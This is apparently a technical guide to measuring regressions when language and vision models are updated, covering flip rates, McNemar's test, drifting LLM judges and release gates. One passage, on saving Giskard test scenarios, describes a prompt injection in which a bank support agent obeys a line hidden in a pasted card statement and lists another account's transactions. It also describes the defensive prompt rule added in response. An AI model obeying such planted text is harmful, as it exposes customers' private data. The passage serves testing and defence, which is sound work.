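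Averages hide such failures because gains offset losses. Cai, Mansimov and colleagues (2022) point out in *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* that a gain of one point could mean that the new version fixed 6% of the cases and broke 5%. To find the broken cases, a tester has to run both versions on the same saved test suite and compare the results case by case.

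### Negative and positive flips

Suppose a suite has 1,000 cases, of which the old version gets 800 right and the new version 820. Every case falls into one of four groups:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old version right** | 740 | 60 | 800 |
| **Old version wrong** | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| **Total** | 820 | 180 | 1,000 |

The 60 cases that only the old version gets right are negative flips, and the 80 that only the new version gets right are positive flips. The accuracy gain is (80 − 60) ÷ 1,000, or two percentage points. The two totals alone don't determine the number of negative flips, which could be anything from zero to 180.

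Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, define the negative flip rate, or NFR, as a share of all N cases:

NFR = (cases that the old version gets right and the new version gets wrong) ÷ N

Here it is 60 ÷ 1,000, or 6%. Some papers use the same name for a different figure. Sheng and Lu, for example, divide by the number of cases the old version got right, which gives 60 ÷ 800, or 7.5%. The two figures differ most when the old version was weak. In their tests on HumanEval's 164 programming problems, the old versions had between 43 and 125 correct answers. Ten negative flips would be 6% of all the problems, but 8% of 125 correct answers and 23% of 43. Flip rates from two papers are therefore directly comparable only if both use the same denominator.

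Cai and colleagues add the negative flip impact, which is the share of the new version's errors that are new:

negative flip impact = NFR ÷ error rate of the new version

In the example it is 6% ÷ 18%, or one third. This helps when comparing updates of very different models, because a version that makes few errors cannot have many negative flips.

Yan and colleagues adjust for accuracy in another way, with the relative NFR. If the two versions' errors were independent, the new version would get 18% of the old version's 800 correct cases wrong, or 144. It actually gets 60 wrong, so the relative NFR is 60 ÷ 144, or 42%. A value near 100% would mean that the new version was no more likely to be right on cases the old version got right than on the others.

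None of these figures covers the 120 cases that both versions get wrong, though the new version may give a different wrong answer on some of them. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) argue in *MUSCLE* that these changes matter too, because users may have learned to work around the old mistake. They propose a wider rate that counts every case where the new answer is wrong and differs from the old one. If 40 of the 120 answers changed, the wider rate would be (60 + 40) ÷ 1,000, or 10%. Other researchers have treated such changes as harmless. Which view is right depends on how the model is used. Shop staff who know that the classifier files warranty questions under "refunds" would notice if they started to turn up under "complaints", but a company that only counts correct labels would not.

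For summaries and other outputs with a graded score, Echterhoff and colleagues count a case as worse if its score drops at all. Most of those drops may be too small to matter, so they also report the average drop.

### How much an update normally changes

Flips occur even when the new version of a model is no better or worse overall than the old one. Yan and colleagues compared two image classifiers that had the same design and training data but started training from different random numbers. Both got 78.3% of the ImageNet validation images right, but they differed on 10.4% of them, which implies a negative flip rate of about 5.2%. Even replacing AlexNet with the far more accurate ResNet-152 produced negative flips on about 3% of the images.

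Text classifiers behave the same way. In *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021) trained BERT with different random seeds and found negative flip rates of 2.3% to 4.2% on four tasks, while average accuracy changed by less than a point. When they replaced the model with a larger BERT, accuracy at recognising duplicate questions rose by 0.35 points, and the negative flip rate was 2.8%. Retraining the smaller model with a new seed had already produced a rate of 2.3% on this task, so the larger size may have had little to do with most of these flips.

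A retrained copy of the old version is a useful control when the developer has the resources to train one. If the copy and the new version have similar flip rates, the new design is probably not the cause of the flips, though they still matter to users.

On CheckList-style tests, which fill templates with words, the flips were far more concentrated. The old BERT model passed all the cases in which one question replaced an adjective with a synonym. One larger BERT model failed 42.3% of them, and the average failure rate over five seeds was 77.0%. Xie and colleagues observed that a model tends to pass or fail almost every case made from the same kind of template. A team that looks only at the overall flip rate could therefore miss that the new version has lost an entire ability.

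### McNemar's test

In the worked example, the new version is two points more accurate on these 1,000 cases, but it might not be on another 1,000. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, uses only the 140 flips to judge whether the difference could be due to chance. The 740 cases that both versions get right and the 120 that both get wrong are no evidence for either version. If the versions were equally accurate, each flip would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

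(positive flips − negative flips)² ÷ (positive flips + negative flips)

which is 20² ÷ 140 = 400 ÷ 140 = 2.86. The matching p-value, from the chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, is about 0.09. Two equally accurate versions would thus produce an imbalance at least this large about one time in 11, so the gain is not significant at the usual 5% level.

Researchers use several variants of the formula. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) includes a continuity correction, which subtracts one from the difference before squaring it. In the example, this gives 19² ÷ 140 = 2.58 and a p-value of about 0.11. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) calculates the probability exactly, treating each flip as a coin toss.

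The exact method matters most when there are few flips. In an example from *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), a new method fixes eight of 20 cases and breaks one. The probability that nine coin tosses split 8–1 or more unevenly, in either direction, is 2 × (1 + 9) ÷ 512, or 0.039. The simple formula gives 0.02, about half the true value.

Suppose the tester had ignored the pairing and compared 80% with 82% as if they came from separate sets of 1,000 cases. The p-value would have been about 0.25. The table shows how much precision this loses:

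| | Standard error of the difference | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Separate averages | 1.75 points | −1.4 to 5.4 points |
| Paired results | 1.18 points | −0.3 to 4.3 points |

The tester would need about 2,200 separate cases for each version to match the paired comparison. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) notes that pairing helps because it controls for the difficulty of the cases. When both versions answer the same questions, an unusually hard set lowers both averages, and the effect cancels out in the difference between them.

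The advantage of comparing the versions case by case shrinks as they agree on fewer cases. With 160 negative and 180 positive flips, the gain would still be two points, but the p-value would be 0.28, no better than from comparing separate averages.

Before running a comparison, a tester can estimate the smallest difference that it is likely to detect. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark with questions in 12 languages, uses the approximation

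smallest detectable difference = 3.42 × √(d ÷ n)

where n is the number of cases and d is the share on which the two systems differ. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 1% significance level. With the benchmark's 322 cases and 12% disagreement, the limit is 6.6 points. For a single language with 26 cases and 25% disagreement it is 33.5 points, so the benchmark does not rank systems by language.

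For the more common 5% significance level, the multiplier is 2.8. In the worked example, d is 0.14 and n is 1,000, so the smallest detectable difference is 3.3 points. Reliably detecting a gain of two points would take about 2,700 cases. The suite was too small for that, so a p-value of 0.09 is weak evidence that the versions are equally good.

The test also assumes that flips are independent, which is often false for generated suites. Suppose the 140 flips come from only 14 source sentences, each with ten typo variants that flip together. The new version has broken six sentences and fixed eight, and the exact p-value is 0.79 instead of about 0.1. One remedy is to score each sentence once, for instance by whether a version gets all its variants right, and run the test on those scores.

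Even a correct p-value reflects only the balance between gains and losses. If an update broke 70 cases and fixed 70 others, McNemar's statistic would be zero despite the 70 new failures. Someone has to read the negative flips to find out whether they are harmless borderline cases or, say, every message that mentions a medical emergency.

How the team built the suite also affects the balance of positive and negative flips. If every case is a past failure of the old version, only positive flips are possible, so a suite that Giskard's scan builds from the old version's problems is biased towards the new version. A suite made up entirely of the old version's past successes can produce only negative flips.

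### Flips that appear only after a perturbation

A new version may keep every correct answer on clean inputs and still become more fragile. To detect this, the tester starts with the cases that both versions get right when clean and then compares the results on the edited inputs. In the worked example there are 740 such cases. Suppose that adding typos gives these results:

| | New version right with typos | New version wrong with typos |
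|---|---|---|
| **Old version right with typos** | 675 | 25 |
| **Old version wrong with typos** | 30 | 10 |

The new version is slightly more robust overall, with 705 correct answers against 700. But it fails on 25 misspelt inputs that the old version handled, and a comparison on clean text would miss all 25 because both versions answer the clean inputs correctly. Leaving out the other 260 cases prevents the tester from mistaking a difference in ordinary accuracy for one in robustness.

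In *Alteron*, Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad (2026) describe a tool that makes this kind of comparison for text classifiers. It saves pairs of original and edited texts, runs both versions of the classifier on them, and calculates each version's pass rate on the originals that both classify correctly. Hossain and colleagues tested three successive updates of a BERT classifier: retraining, distillation (training a smaller model to imitate the larger one) and quantization (storing the model's numbers less precisely). In 16 of 81 comparisons, the pass rate dropped enough for the tool to report it. Distillation caused the most drops, and quantization caused only one.

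In the most striking case, a classifier that decides whether one sentence follows from another rose from 46% to 73% accuracy after retraining. But on the 7,513 originals that both versions got right, the pass rate after adding spaces fell from 69% to 45%. The new version therefore failed at least 1,800 cases that the old version passed, and more if it also fixed some of the old version's failures.

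The old version was an unusually poor classifier, though. Its accuracy was 46%, while Xie and colleagues measured about 84% for BERT on the same task, so few companies would have been using it. The result shows that accuracy and robustness can move in opposite directions, but it is a poor guide to how far they do so in a typical update.

For image classifiers under attack, Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, define a robustness negative flip slightly differently. It is an image for which an attack finds no damaging change against the old model but does find one against the new model. They run a separate attack on each model, because the change that fools one may not fool the other. As a formula, the rate over m images is

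(1/m) × number of images with f_old(x′) = y and f_new(x″) ≠ y

where y is the correct label, and x′ and x″ are the images that the attack produces against the old and new models. This definition does not require both models to be right on the clean image, so an ordinary negative flip can also count as a robustness flip. Angioni and colleagues found that such overlaps were rare.

They took seven robust CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, numbered M1 to M7 from least to most robust, and treated each pair as an update. They attacked 2,000 test images with APGD, the automatic version of projected gradient descent, using changes of at most 8/255. Even when the new model was more robust on average, about 2% to 6% of the images were robustness negative flips. The table shows four of the updates. The robust error is the share of images that a model gets wrong under attack, and the rate of positive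 flips can be calculated from the other figures.

| Update | Robust error, old model | Robust error, new model | Negative flips | Positive flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3 to M5 | 41.55% | 40.65% | 6.30% | 7.20% |
| M4 to M5 | 40.90% | 40.65% | 5.45% | 5.70% |
| M5 to M7 | 40.65% | 36.70% | 4.95% | 8.90% |
| M1 to M7 | 44.15% | 36.70% | 3.25% | 10.70% |

From M3 to M5, 126 images became vulnerable and 144 became safe. McNemar's statistic is 18² ÷ 270 = 1.2, with a p-value of 0.27, so these images alone are not enough to show that M5 is more robust. The update from M1 to M7 is a clear improvement, but it still made 65 images vulnerable. A spammer or malware author needs only one input that works, so the images that became safe do not make up for these 65.

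Some flips may come from the attack, since a failed search does not prove that an image was safe for the old model. Attacking the same model twice from different random starting points would show how many flips the search alone produces. Angioni and colleagues' comparison of each model with itself does not measure this, because it has no flips by definition.

### Reliable change in models that answer at random

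With language models, flips can also occur because the answers can vary at random. If two versions both have a 60% chance of answering a question correctly, a single run of each can still show a negative flip.

Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, dealt with this by asking each model every question ten times at a temperature of 0.7. The study used 2,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, split equally among physics, law, psychology and economics. It compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1, and Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3, all with seven or eight billion parameters, and collected 80,000 answers in total.

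To separate real changes from noise, Cacioli borrowed the Reliable Change Index from clinical psychology. Therapists use it to judge whether a patient's score on a questionnaire has changed by more than the questionnaire's own measurement error. The adapted version treats each question as a patient:

1. For each question and model, calculate p, the share of the ten answers that are correct.
2. Split each question's ten answers at random into two groups of five and measure how closely the two sets of scores agree across all questions. After 1,000 splits and a correction for the smaller groups, this gives the reliability r, where 1 means no noise.
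3. Calculate each model's standard error of measurement, SEM = SD(p) × √(1 − r), where SD(p) is the standard deviation of p across the questions.
4. Combine the two models' errors: S = √(SEM_old² + SEM_new²).
5. Divide each question's change by the result: RCI = (p_new − p_old) ÷ S. A value above 1.96 is a reliable improvement, and one below −1.96 is a reliable deterioration.

For the Llama pair, S was 0.085. A question that went from four correct answers out of ten to seven would have an index of 0.3 ÷ 0.085 = 3.5, a reliable improvement.

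Average accuracy rose by 1.6 points from Llama 3 to 3.1 and by 2.8 points from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3. Yet 21% of the questions changed reliably in the Llama update and 28% in the Qwen update, and many got worse:

| | Llama 3 to 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in average accuracy | +1.6 points | +2.8 points |
| Reliably improved | 11.0% | 15.3% |
| Reliably deteriorated | 10.3% | 12.7% |
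| No reliable change | 78.7% | 72.0% |

The subjects in which deteriorations outnumbered improvements also differed, with physics for Llama and law for Qwen. Each new version improved in the other three subjects. A law firm that upgraded to Qwen 3 because of its higher average could have ended up with a worse model for legal work.

The index is less strict than it sounds. Because p moves in steps of 0.1, the 1.96 limit amounts to a change of two answers out of ten for both pairs. If both versions have exactly a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, their sets of ten answers will differ by two or more correct answers about half the time, so the index would often report a reliable change where there was none. The limit is this low because the calculation uses one average error for all questions, and the average is pulled down by the many questions that models always answered correctly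 or always answered incorrectly.

The size of the changes is better evidence that most were real. Among the questions that changed reliably, the median shift was five answers out of ten for Llama and nine for Qwen. About 15% of all questions shifted by at least four answers in the Llama update, and 24% did in the Qwen update. Chance would produce shifts that large on at most about 12% of questions even if every answer were a coin toss, and most questions were much less uncertain than that.

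Cacioli also compared the counts with a permutation baseline, made by shuffling the version labels 1,000 times. For Qwen, 306 questions improved, just above the baseline's 95th percentile of 299, while 254 deteriorated, which is below it. But the baseline may not be a good test of noise. Tossing a coin to decide the direction of each of Qwen's 560 changes would give almost exactly the same 95th percentile, which suggests that the shuffling altered only the direction of the changes, not their number. If so, improvements and deteriorations could not both exceed 299, because they total only 560.

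The paper's Llama figures are inconsistent. It reports that 426 questions changed reliably, which is 44.7% of the 952 left after excluding those that both versions always got right or always got wrong. Elsewhere it reports 321 improvements and 270 deteriorations, a total of 591, or 62.1% of the 952. The overall figure of 21% matches the count of 426. If that count is correct, about 220 questions improved and 206 deteriorated, and neither number exceeds the Llama baseline of 229, although the paper reports that both do.

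For the Llama pair, Cacioli also ran each model once at a temperature of zero, the usual way to count flips. This flagged 329 questions as changed, but 83 of them, or 25%, had no reliable change according to the index. Those 83 were about 5% of the roughly 1,570 questions without a reliable change, not the 25% given in the paper's summary.

The single run also missed 179 of the 425 questions that had changed reliably, or 42%. At a temperature of zero, a model gives its most probable answer, so the output may not change when the chance of a correct answer falls from 90% to 60%. Whether that counts as a miss depends on the temperature at which the model will be used. A company that uses zero will get the same answer as before, while one that uses 0.7 will see four times as many errors on that question. Asking ten times may be unnecessary, since Cacioli estimates that three answers per question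 are enough for a reliability of 0.9.

### When the judge is the model that changes

LLM judges also change when their developers update them. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (October 2026), Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab tested how updates affect judges that grade how relevant a passage is to a search query. They compared successive versions from six model families: Gemini Flash, Gemini Flash Lite, GPT Mini, GPT Nano, Qwen and Llama. They treated human grades from 0 to 3 on two standard collections as the correct answers, and defined a negative flip as a passage that only the older version graded exactly right.

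They kept the instructions fixed and tried two kinds. UMBRELA asks for a grade in a single prompt. EXAM first has a model write questions that a relevant passage should answer, and the judge then rates how well the passage answers each one. Newer versions were not consistently better judges with either. The table shows some of the flip rates with UMBRELA:

| Update of the judge | Negative flips |
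|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash | 2.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 3.5 Flash Lite | 5.7% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | 6.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | 22.6% |
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | 28.0% |

The 28.0% that Yu and colleagues report must be a share of all the passages, although they describe it as a share of GPT-4o Mini's correct judgements. Exact agreement with the human grades fell from 56% with GPT-4o Mini to 36% with GPT-5 Mini on one collection, and from 60% to 39% on the other. For agreement to fall that far, GPT-5 Mini must have misgraded at least 36% of the passages that GPT-4o Mini graded correctly. Taken as a share of all the passages, 28.0% means that it misgraded about half of them.

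The choice of denominator also explains the reported asymmetry between upgrading and downgrading. Upgrading from Llama 3 to 3.1 produced 6.7% negative flips, while going back from 3.1 to 3 produced 21.8%. The negative flips of a downgrade are the positive flips of the upgrade, so the difference of 15 points is the newer version's gain in accuracy. Comparing the two rates therefore adds no information beyond the versions' average accuracies.

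EXAM had a higher negative flip rate than UMBRELA on small updates and a lower one on the largest update. From Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash, the rate was 11.5% with EXAM and 4.8% with UMBRELA. From GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini, it was 11.5% with EXAM and 28.0% with UMBRELA. Gemini 3.8 Flash attributed 18% of the newer Gemini judges' errors with EXAM to a final grade that contradicted the judge's own reasoning.

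Yu and colleagues ran the Gemini judges three times on one collection to rule out randomness, and the average agreement hardly changed. But a stable average can also hide judgments that flip between runs, so some of the 2.3% for the latest Gemini update could be noise. The drop of about 20 points for GPT-5 Mini is far too large to be noise.

A team that updates its judge and its model together cannot tell which update caused a result to flip. It should grade the saved outputs of both model versions with the same judge, and check any new judge against human labels before adopting it.

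## Keeping results comparable over many releases

Over several years of releases, a team may rewrite its prompt, correct its scoring code, replace its judge and add test cases. Any of these can change the score. The team can attribute a difference in score between two releases to the model only if everything else stayed the same.

| What to keep fixed | How a change in it can look like a change in the model |
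|---|---|
| Test cases, including the edited text | New typos may be easier or harder to read than the old ones |
| Random seeds | Another seed puts the typo in another word |
| Prompt, with any worked examples | A model may handle one layout much better than another |
| Decoding settings, such as temperature and maximum length | A lower length limit cuts off answers before the result |
| Scoring code and library version | A new rule for finding the answer accepts outputs that the old rule rejected |
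| Judge model, its version and its instructions | A stricter judge rejects more answers |

*Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) shows how large these effects can be. It reports scores for several models on ARC, a set of school science questions, with two common prompt styles. One lists lettered options and asks for a letter. The other, called cloze, compares the probabilities the model gives to the text of each answer. Falcon 7B scored 40.2% with cloze and 25.9% with letters, while Mistral 7B scored 50.1% with cloze and 72.4% with letters. A team that switched from cloze to letters between releases would record a 14-point loss for an unchanged Falcon and a 22-point gain for an unchanged Mistral.

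Small scoring details also affect results. The MMLU benchmark covers 57 subjects of different sizes, and averaging over subjects instead of questions changes the result by several points. Biderman and colleagues recommend publishing the exact evaluation code and prompts, and their library can save every output. With saved outputs, a team can rescore an old release with corrected code without rerunning the model.

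Sometimes a setting has to change, for instance because a company withdraws the model used as judge. The team can then score the old release with both judges before testing the new release. The gap between the two scores is the effect of changing the judge.

### Rerunning a saved suite

In LangTest, one line reruns a saved suite on another model: `Harness.load(save_dir='testsuite', model=new_model).run()`. John Snow Labs gives an example of an automatic pipeline that trains a model, runs the saved suite on it and deploys the model only if its score exceeds a threshold. A tester should check whether the suite's expected results are the old model's outputs, because if they are, a new model that corrects an old mistake will fail that test case.

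Version 2 of Giskard's library can also save a suite to a folder and load it again, according to Giskard's *Test suite reference*. The log in Giskard's notebook on the Twitter sentiment model shows that the library edits the tweets during each run. The suite therefore contains instructions for making typos rather than the misspelt tweets, so a later version of the library could produce different typos.

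A suite generated from a scan of the old model also favours the new model. Suppose two versions each fail 100 of 1,000 cases, with 40 failures in common. On a suite made from the old version's 100 failures, the old version scores 0% and the new one 60%, although they fail equally often on the full set. A suite made from the new version's failures would reverse the result.

The bias is milder in the Twitter suite because each of its seven tests covers all the tweets that an edit changes, including those the old model handled. But the suite still cannot detect a new weakness to edits it leaves out, such as swapped gendered words. A fairer suite includes every type of edit the team cares about, chosen before anyone sees the results. Alternatively, the team can scan both versions and run the two resulting suites on each version.

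Version 3 of Giskard's library, which tests agents, has a language model write new scenarios for every scan, so the pass rate can change even when the agent doesn't. Giskard's *Save and Version a Scan Suite* recommends generating the scenarios once and saving them as a text file, which testers can replay against any later version of the agent. The file contains the questions and checks, but not the agent, the judge model or the documents from which the library wrote the questions. Testers therefore need to record the judge and the documents separately, along with the library version, the seed and the description of the agent given to the generator.

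In one of the guide's examples, a customer pastes a card statement into a chat with a bank's support agent. One line of the statement is an instruction to list another account's transactions, and the agent obeys. The developers add a sentence to the agent's prompt saying that pasted text is never an instruction, then rerun the suite. If the scenario now passes, the new sentence probably helped against that wording, but other wordings of the attack may still work. A single pass could also be luck, so Giskard advises running the scenario several times before trusting the fix.

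### GPT-4 between March and June 2023

The best-known dispute about a model changing over time began in July 2023 with *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 on the same questions. One task was to decide whether a number is prime, and the prompt asked the model to think step by step. On the 500 numbers used in the paper's first version, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4% (Scientific American, *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*).

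All 500 numbers were prime, so a model could get every question right by always answering "yes". AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* pointed this out and added a test on 500 composite numbers, none of which had a factor below 30. The March version called almost all of them prime, while the June version called almost all of them composite. By this account, neither version could identify primes, and the update had only changed which answer GPT-4 defaulted to. One March answer listed all the primes to try as divisors of 19,997, then stated that none of them divided it, without doing any of the divisions.

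Chen and colleagues later revised the paper and added 500 composite numbers of their own. Accuracy on the balanced set fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The objection that the test contained only primes applies to the first version, although people often quote it with these figures.

The new numbers had a different weakness. The researchers drew the composites at random from those between 1,000 and 20,000, and about 67% of these end in an even digit or a 5. A model that rejected those and called everything else prime would get all the primes and 67% of the composites right, or 84% overall, which is the March version's score. This shortcut explains how the same model could score 84% on one test and fail nearly all of the critics' composites, though the matching score does not prove that GPT-4 used it.

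A better test set would have had three groups of numbers, each scored separately. The exact percentages below come from the two versions of the paper. The other entries are estimates based on both sets of results.

| Numbers | March version | June version |
|---|---|---|
| Primes | 97.6% right | 2.4% right |
| Composites with no small factor | Nearly all wrong | Nearly all right |
| Composites ending in an even digit or 5 | Probably most right | Nearly all right |

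On equal numbers of primes and hard composites, both versions would have scored about 50%, the same as guessing. The test would have shown that the model's habits had changed a lot, but that neither version could tell primes from hard composites.

Another task in the paper is harder to dismiss because always answering "yes" was no help. GPT-4 had to count the "happy" numbers in a short range. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 gives 1 + 9 = 10, which gives 1. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2%, and the average length of its answers fell from 2,164 characters to 10. The June version had stopped writing out the steps, even though the prompt asked for them.

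When the prompt did not ask for steps, the scores were 27.0% in March and 32.0% in June. The June version was slightly better at answering directly, which supports the view that a habit had changed. A product that relied on the old prompt still performed worse. AI as Normal Technology makes the same point about software built on a model that later changes. A team can test each new version twice, once with the existing prompt and once with a prompt adapted to that version. The first result shows what will break if the team changes nothing, and the second shows whether a new prompt can fix it.

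The study also shows that identical conditions can be unfair to one version. GPT-3.5 wrote longer solutions in June than in March, and some ran into the length limit before reaching an answer. In the coding task, the June version of GPT-4 added text around its programs. The original scoring only checked whether the whole output would run, so a correct program could count as a failure.

### Frozen suites, refreshed suites and a shared core

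If a team never changes its test suite, it can compare this year's score with one from three years ago, but the suite becomes less useful over time. Customers start asking about new products, the cases may leak into training data, and the team gradually adjusts its prompts to the cases it knows. Eventually every release may score 98%. Refreshing the suite avoids these problems, but the new scores are not comparable with the old ones.

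The simplest way to link results from an old and a new suite is to run the old model on the new suite. If the old model is no longer available, cases that appear in both suites can provide the link, much as examiners repeat some questions from year to year to compare classes.

Suppose each suite has 1,000 cases, of which 400 belong to the core:

| | Core (400) | Other cases (600) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
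| Old model, old suite | 360 right (90%) | 490 right (82%) | 85% |
| New model, new suite | 368 right (92%) | 452 right (75%) | 82% |

The total score fell by three points, but the new model did two points better than the old one on the core cases, which both models answered. The new cases are probably harder. Nobody can tell how the old model would have done on them, so the core supports a comparison only on the kinds of cases it contains. The core should therefore have the same mix of topics and difficulty as the rest of the suite, and the team should keep it private.

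A small core gives an imprecise link. If the two models disagree on 10% of the core, the smallest difference that 400 cases are likely to detect is about 4.4 points, so the gain of two points could be chance. The core also becomes outdated. A team can replace a fifth of it at each release, so that neighbouring releases still share most of it. Comparing distant releases then requires adding up several links, each with its own error. If each link has a standard error of 1.6 points, five links have a combined standard error of about 3.5 points.

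### Training on the edits that the suite tests

When a model fails a test, LangTest can help repair it. Its `augment()` function uses the test results to add edited examples to the training data. The user then retrains the model and runs the saved suite again.

The added examples are new, so the model does not train on the saved cases, but the library generates them with the same method as the tests, according to John Snow Labs. A model that failed on typos is trained on LangTest's typos and then tested on more of them. A higher score shows that the model has learned to handle this type of edit, but it is weak evidence that the model will handle anything else. The embedding model, for example, improved on wrong characters but not on missing words.

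To find out how far the improvement carries over, a team can leave some types of edit out of the training data. Here is an example with invented pass rates:

| Edit | In the training data? | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard typos | Yes | 50% | 88% |
| Capitals | Yes | 71% | 93% |
| Scanning errors | No | 55% | 64% |
| Slang | No | 68% | 67% |

Training on typos helped somewhat with scanning errors, which also change single characters, but not with slang. An average over all four edits would rise by 17 points and hide this difference.

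The team should hold out whole families of edits. If it trains on keyboard typos and holds out swapped letters, the held-out score will be too high because the two are so similar. The training sentences should also differ from those in the suite. A copy of the model retrained without the edited examples is again a useful control.

Holding out an edit that imitates a mistake real users make can leave the finished model worse at handling that mistake, because it never trains on it. To avoid this, a team can train several trial models, each with a different family of edits left out of training, and test each model on the family it missed. The team can then train the final model on every family and use the trial results to estimate how it will handle edits that nobody thought of.

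### Release gates

A release gate is a rule that stops a new version from reaching users if it does too badly on a test. In January 2026, Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, proposed one for products such as clinical research software. It uses a frozen suite of important cases: the product's main tasks and the failures that testers have already found. The suite runs automatically whenever any of three things changes:

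- the model or its provider
- the prompt, or the way the software ranks the documents it retrieves
- the documents themselves, if the update is a major one

The last two matter because the model may answer differently even if nobody has changed it. The gate allows the wording to change but checks for new factual errors, weaker refusals, leaks of private data and larger differences in how the system treats different groups.

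Zhou based the framework on earlier research, regulators' guidance and experience with one product's help assistant. It leaves each organisation to set its own thresholds and to decide in advance which results block a release and which lead to further review.

LangTest's example pipeline uses a fixed minimum score. With a minimum of 80%, a model could fall from 95% to 81% and still pass. A release check can prevent this by also limiting how far the score may drop from an earlier release. The allowed drop should depend on how much harm an error does. For a shop that sorts 50,000 messages a month, a drop of one percentage point means 500 more misrouted messages each month.

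A cautious rule is to accept the new version only if the whole 95% interval for the change lies above the tolerated loss. With a tolerance of one point, an update with an interval from −0.3 to 4.3 points would pass, even though the results don't show that it is better than the old version. The table shows how many cases a suite needs to give an equally good new version an 80% chance of passing, if the two versions disagree on 10% of cases.

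| Tolerated loss | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| 3 points | about 870 |
| 2 points | about 2,000 |
| 1 point | about 7,800 |

With a smaller suite, the gate will often block good releases. The team then has to add cases, tolerate a larger loss or send uncertain results to a person.

A gate that allows each release to score one point lower than the one before can also allow a loss of ten points over ten releases. Testers should therefore compare each release with a fixed earlier version as well as with its predecessor.

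A bank may want to block any release that reveals another customer's data, however good the release's average score. But if a suite has 200 such cases and each has a 1% chance of failing at random, 87% of runs will include at least one failure (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). The team could rerun each failed case five times and block the release only if the case fails at least twice more. A case with a 1% failure rate would do so about once in 1,000 sets of five reruns. However, a case that fails 10% of the time would pass this check 92% of the time, so a person should read every one of the most dangerous failures.

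A frozen suite cannot cover questions nobody anticipated, so Zhou also suggests running a new version alongside the existing process for a while and recording its answers without acting on them.

### Predicting negative flips

If a program could predict which inputs a new version will get wrong, it could send those to the old version or to a person. Sheng and Lu tested this in August 2026 on six updates of open models with seven to nine billion parameters. Five were ordinary updates, such as Llama 3 to 3.1, and the sixth was the much larger step from Llama 2 to 3.

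They looked for signals that a program can calculate while the model is in use. One is the new model's confidence, the probability it gives its own answer. Another is likelihood drift, which measures how much more probable the new model's answer is under the new model than under the old one. They scored each signal by the chance that it ranks a random negative flip as riskier than a random case that did not flip. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect signal scores 1.

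No signal worked well on every benchmark. On the multiple-choice questions of MMLU-Pro, low confidence predicted flips well, with scores of 0.82 to 0.85 across the five ordinary updates. On MATH, a set of harder maths problems, adding likelihood drift to confidence raised the score by 0.06 to 0.08 for three updates and made almost no difference for the other two. On the programming problems of HumanEval, adding it changed the score by anything from a loss of 0.11 to a gain of 0.22, but each update had only 10 to 17 negative flips, so much of this variation could be chance.

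The good scores on MMLU-Pro also depend on knowing which questions the old model got right. Without that knowledge, which a company rarely has for new inputs, confidence scored only 0.59 to 0.63. Low confidence also marks questions that both versions get wrong. Directly comparing the probabilities that the two versions gave to the answer options did better, at 0.67 to 0.77, but this doesn't show whether a changed answer is a loss or a gain.

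Sheng and Lu then tried sending the riskiest 10% of inputs back to the old model. Choosing inputs at random would catch about 10% of the flips.

| Update and task | Flips caught using confidence | Flips caught by comparing versions | Change in accuracy when comparing versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 to 2.5, maths problems | 40.0% | 26.7% | −0.3 points |
| Llama 3 to 3.1, programming | 15.4% | 30.8% | 0.0 points |
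| Gemma 1.1 to 2, programming | 0.0% | 29.4% | +1.8 points |

The old model repairs some negative flips but gets other inputs wrong that the new model would have got right. Only the Gemma update had a clear net gain, and its 1.8 points amount to about three of the 164 problems. The researchers picked the signals after seeing the results, so a company that had to choose in advance would probably do worse. It would also have to keep both models running.

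### MUSCLE: training the new version to keep old answers

A developer can instead try to train the new version to produce fewer flips. Echterhoff and colleagues designed MUSCLE for companies that adapt a general model to a task by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights, without changing the general model itself. When a new general model comes out, the company has to train a new adapter, and some answers change.

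MUSCLE starts from a copy of the new adapter and trains it further on the same task. At each token of a training example, it checks whether the adapted model's most probable token is correct. If so, training pulls the model's probabilities towards those of the ordinary new version. If not, training pulls them towards those of the old version, which may be right or may at least make a mistake that users already know. The old model is needed only during training.

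| Task and update | Negative flip rate, ordinary update | With MUSCLE | Accuracy, ordinary update | With MUSCLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the next sentence, Llama 1 to 2 | 10.3% | 6.1% | 72.9% | 79.5% |
| Choosing the next sentence, Phi 1.5 to 2 | 3.1% | 3.3% | 78.0% | 77.9% |
| Maths problems, Phi 1.5 to 2 | 5.9% | 4.2% | 48.2% | 50.7% |
| Maths problems, Phi 1 to 1.5 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 30.0% | 27.0% |

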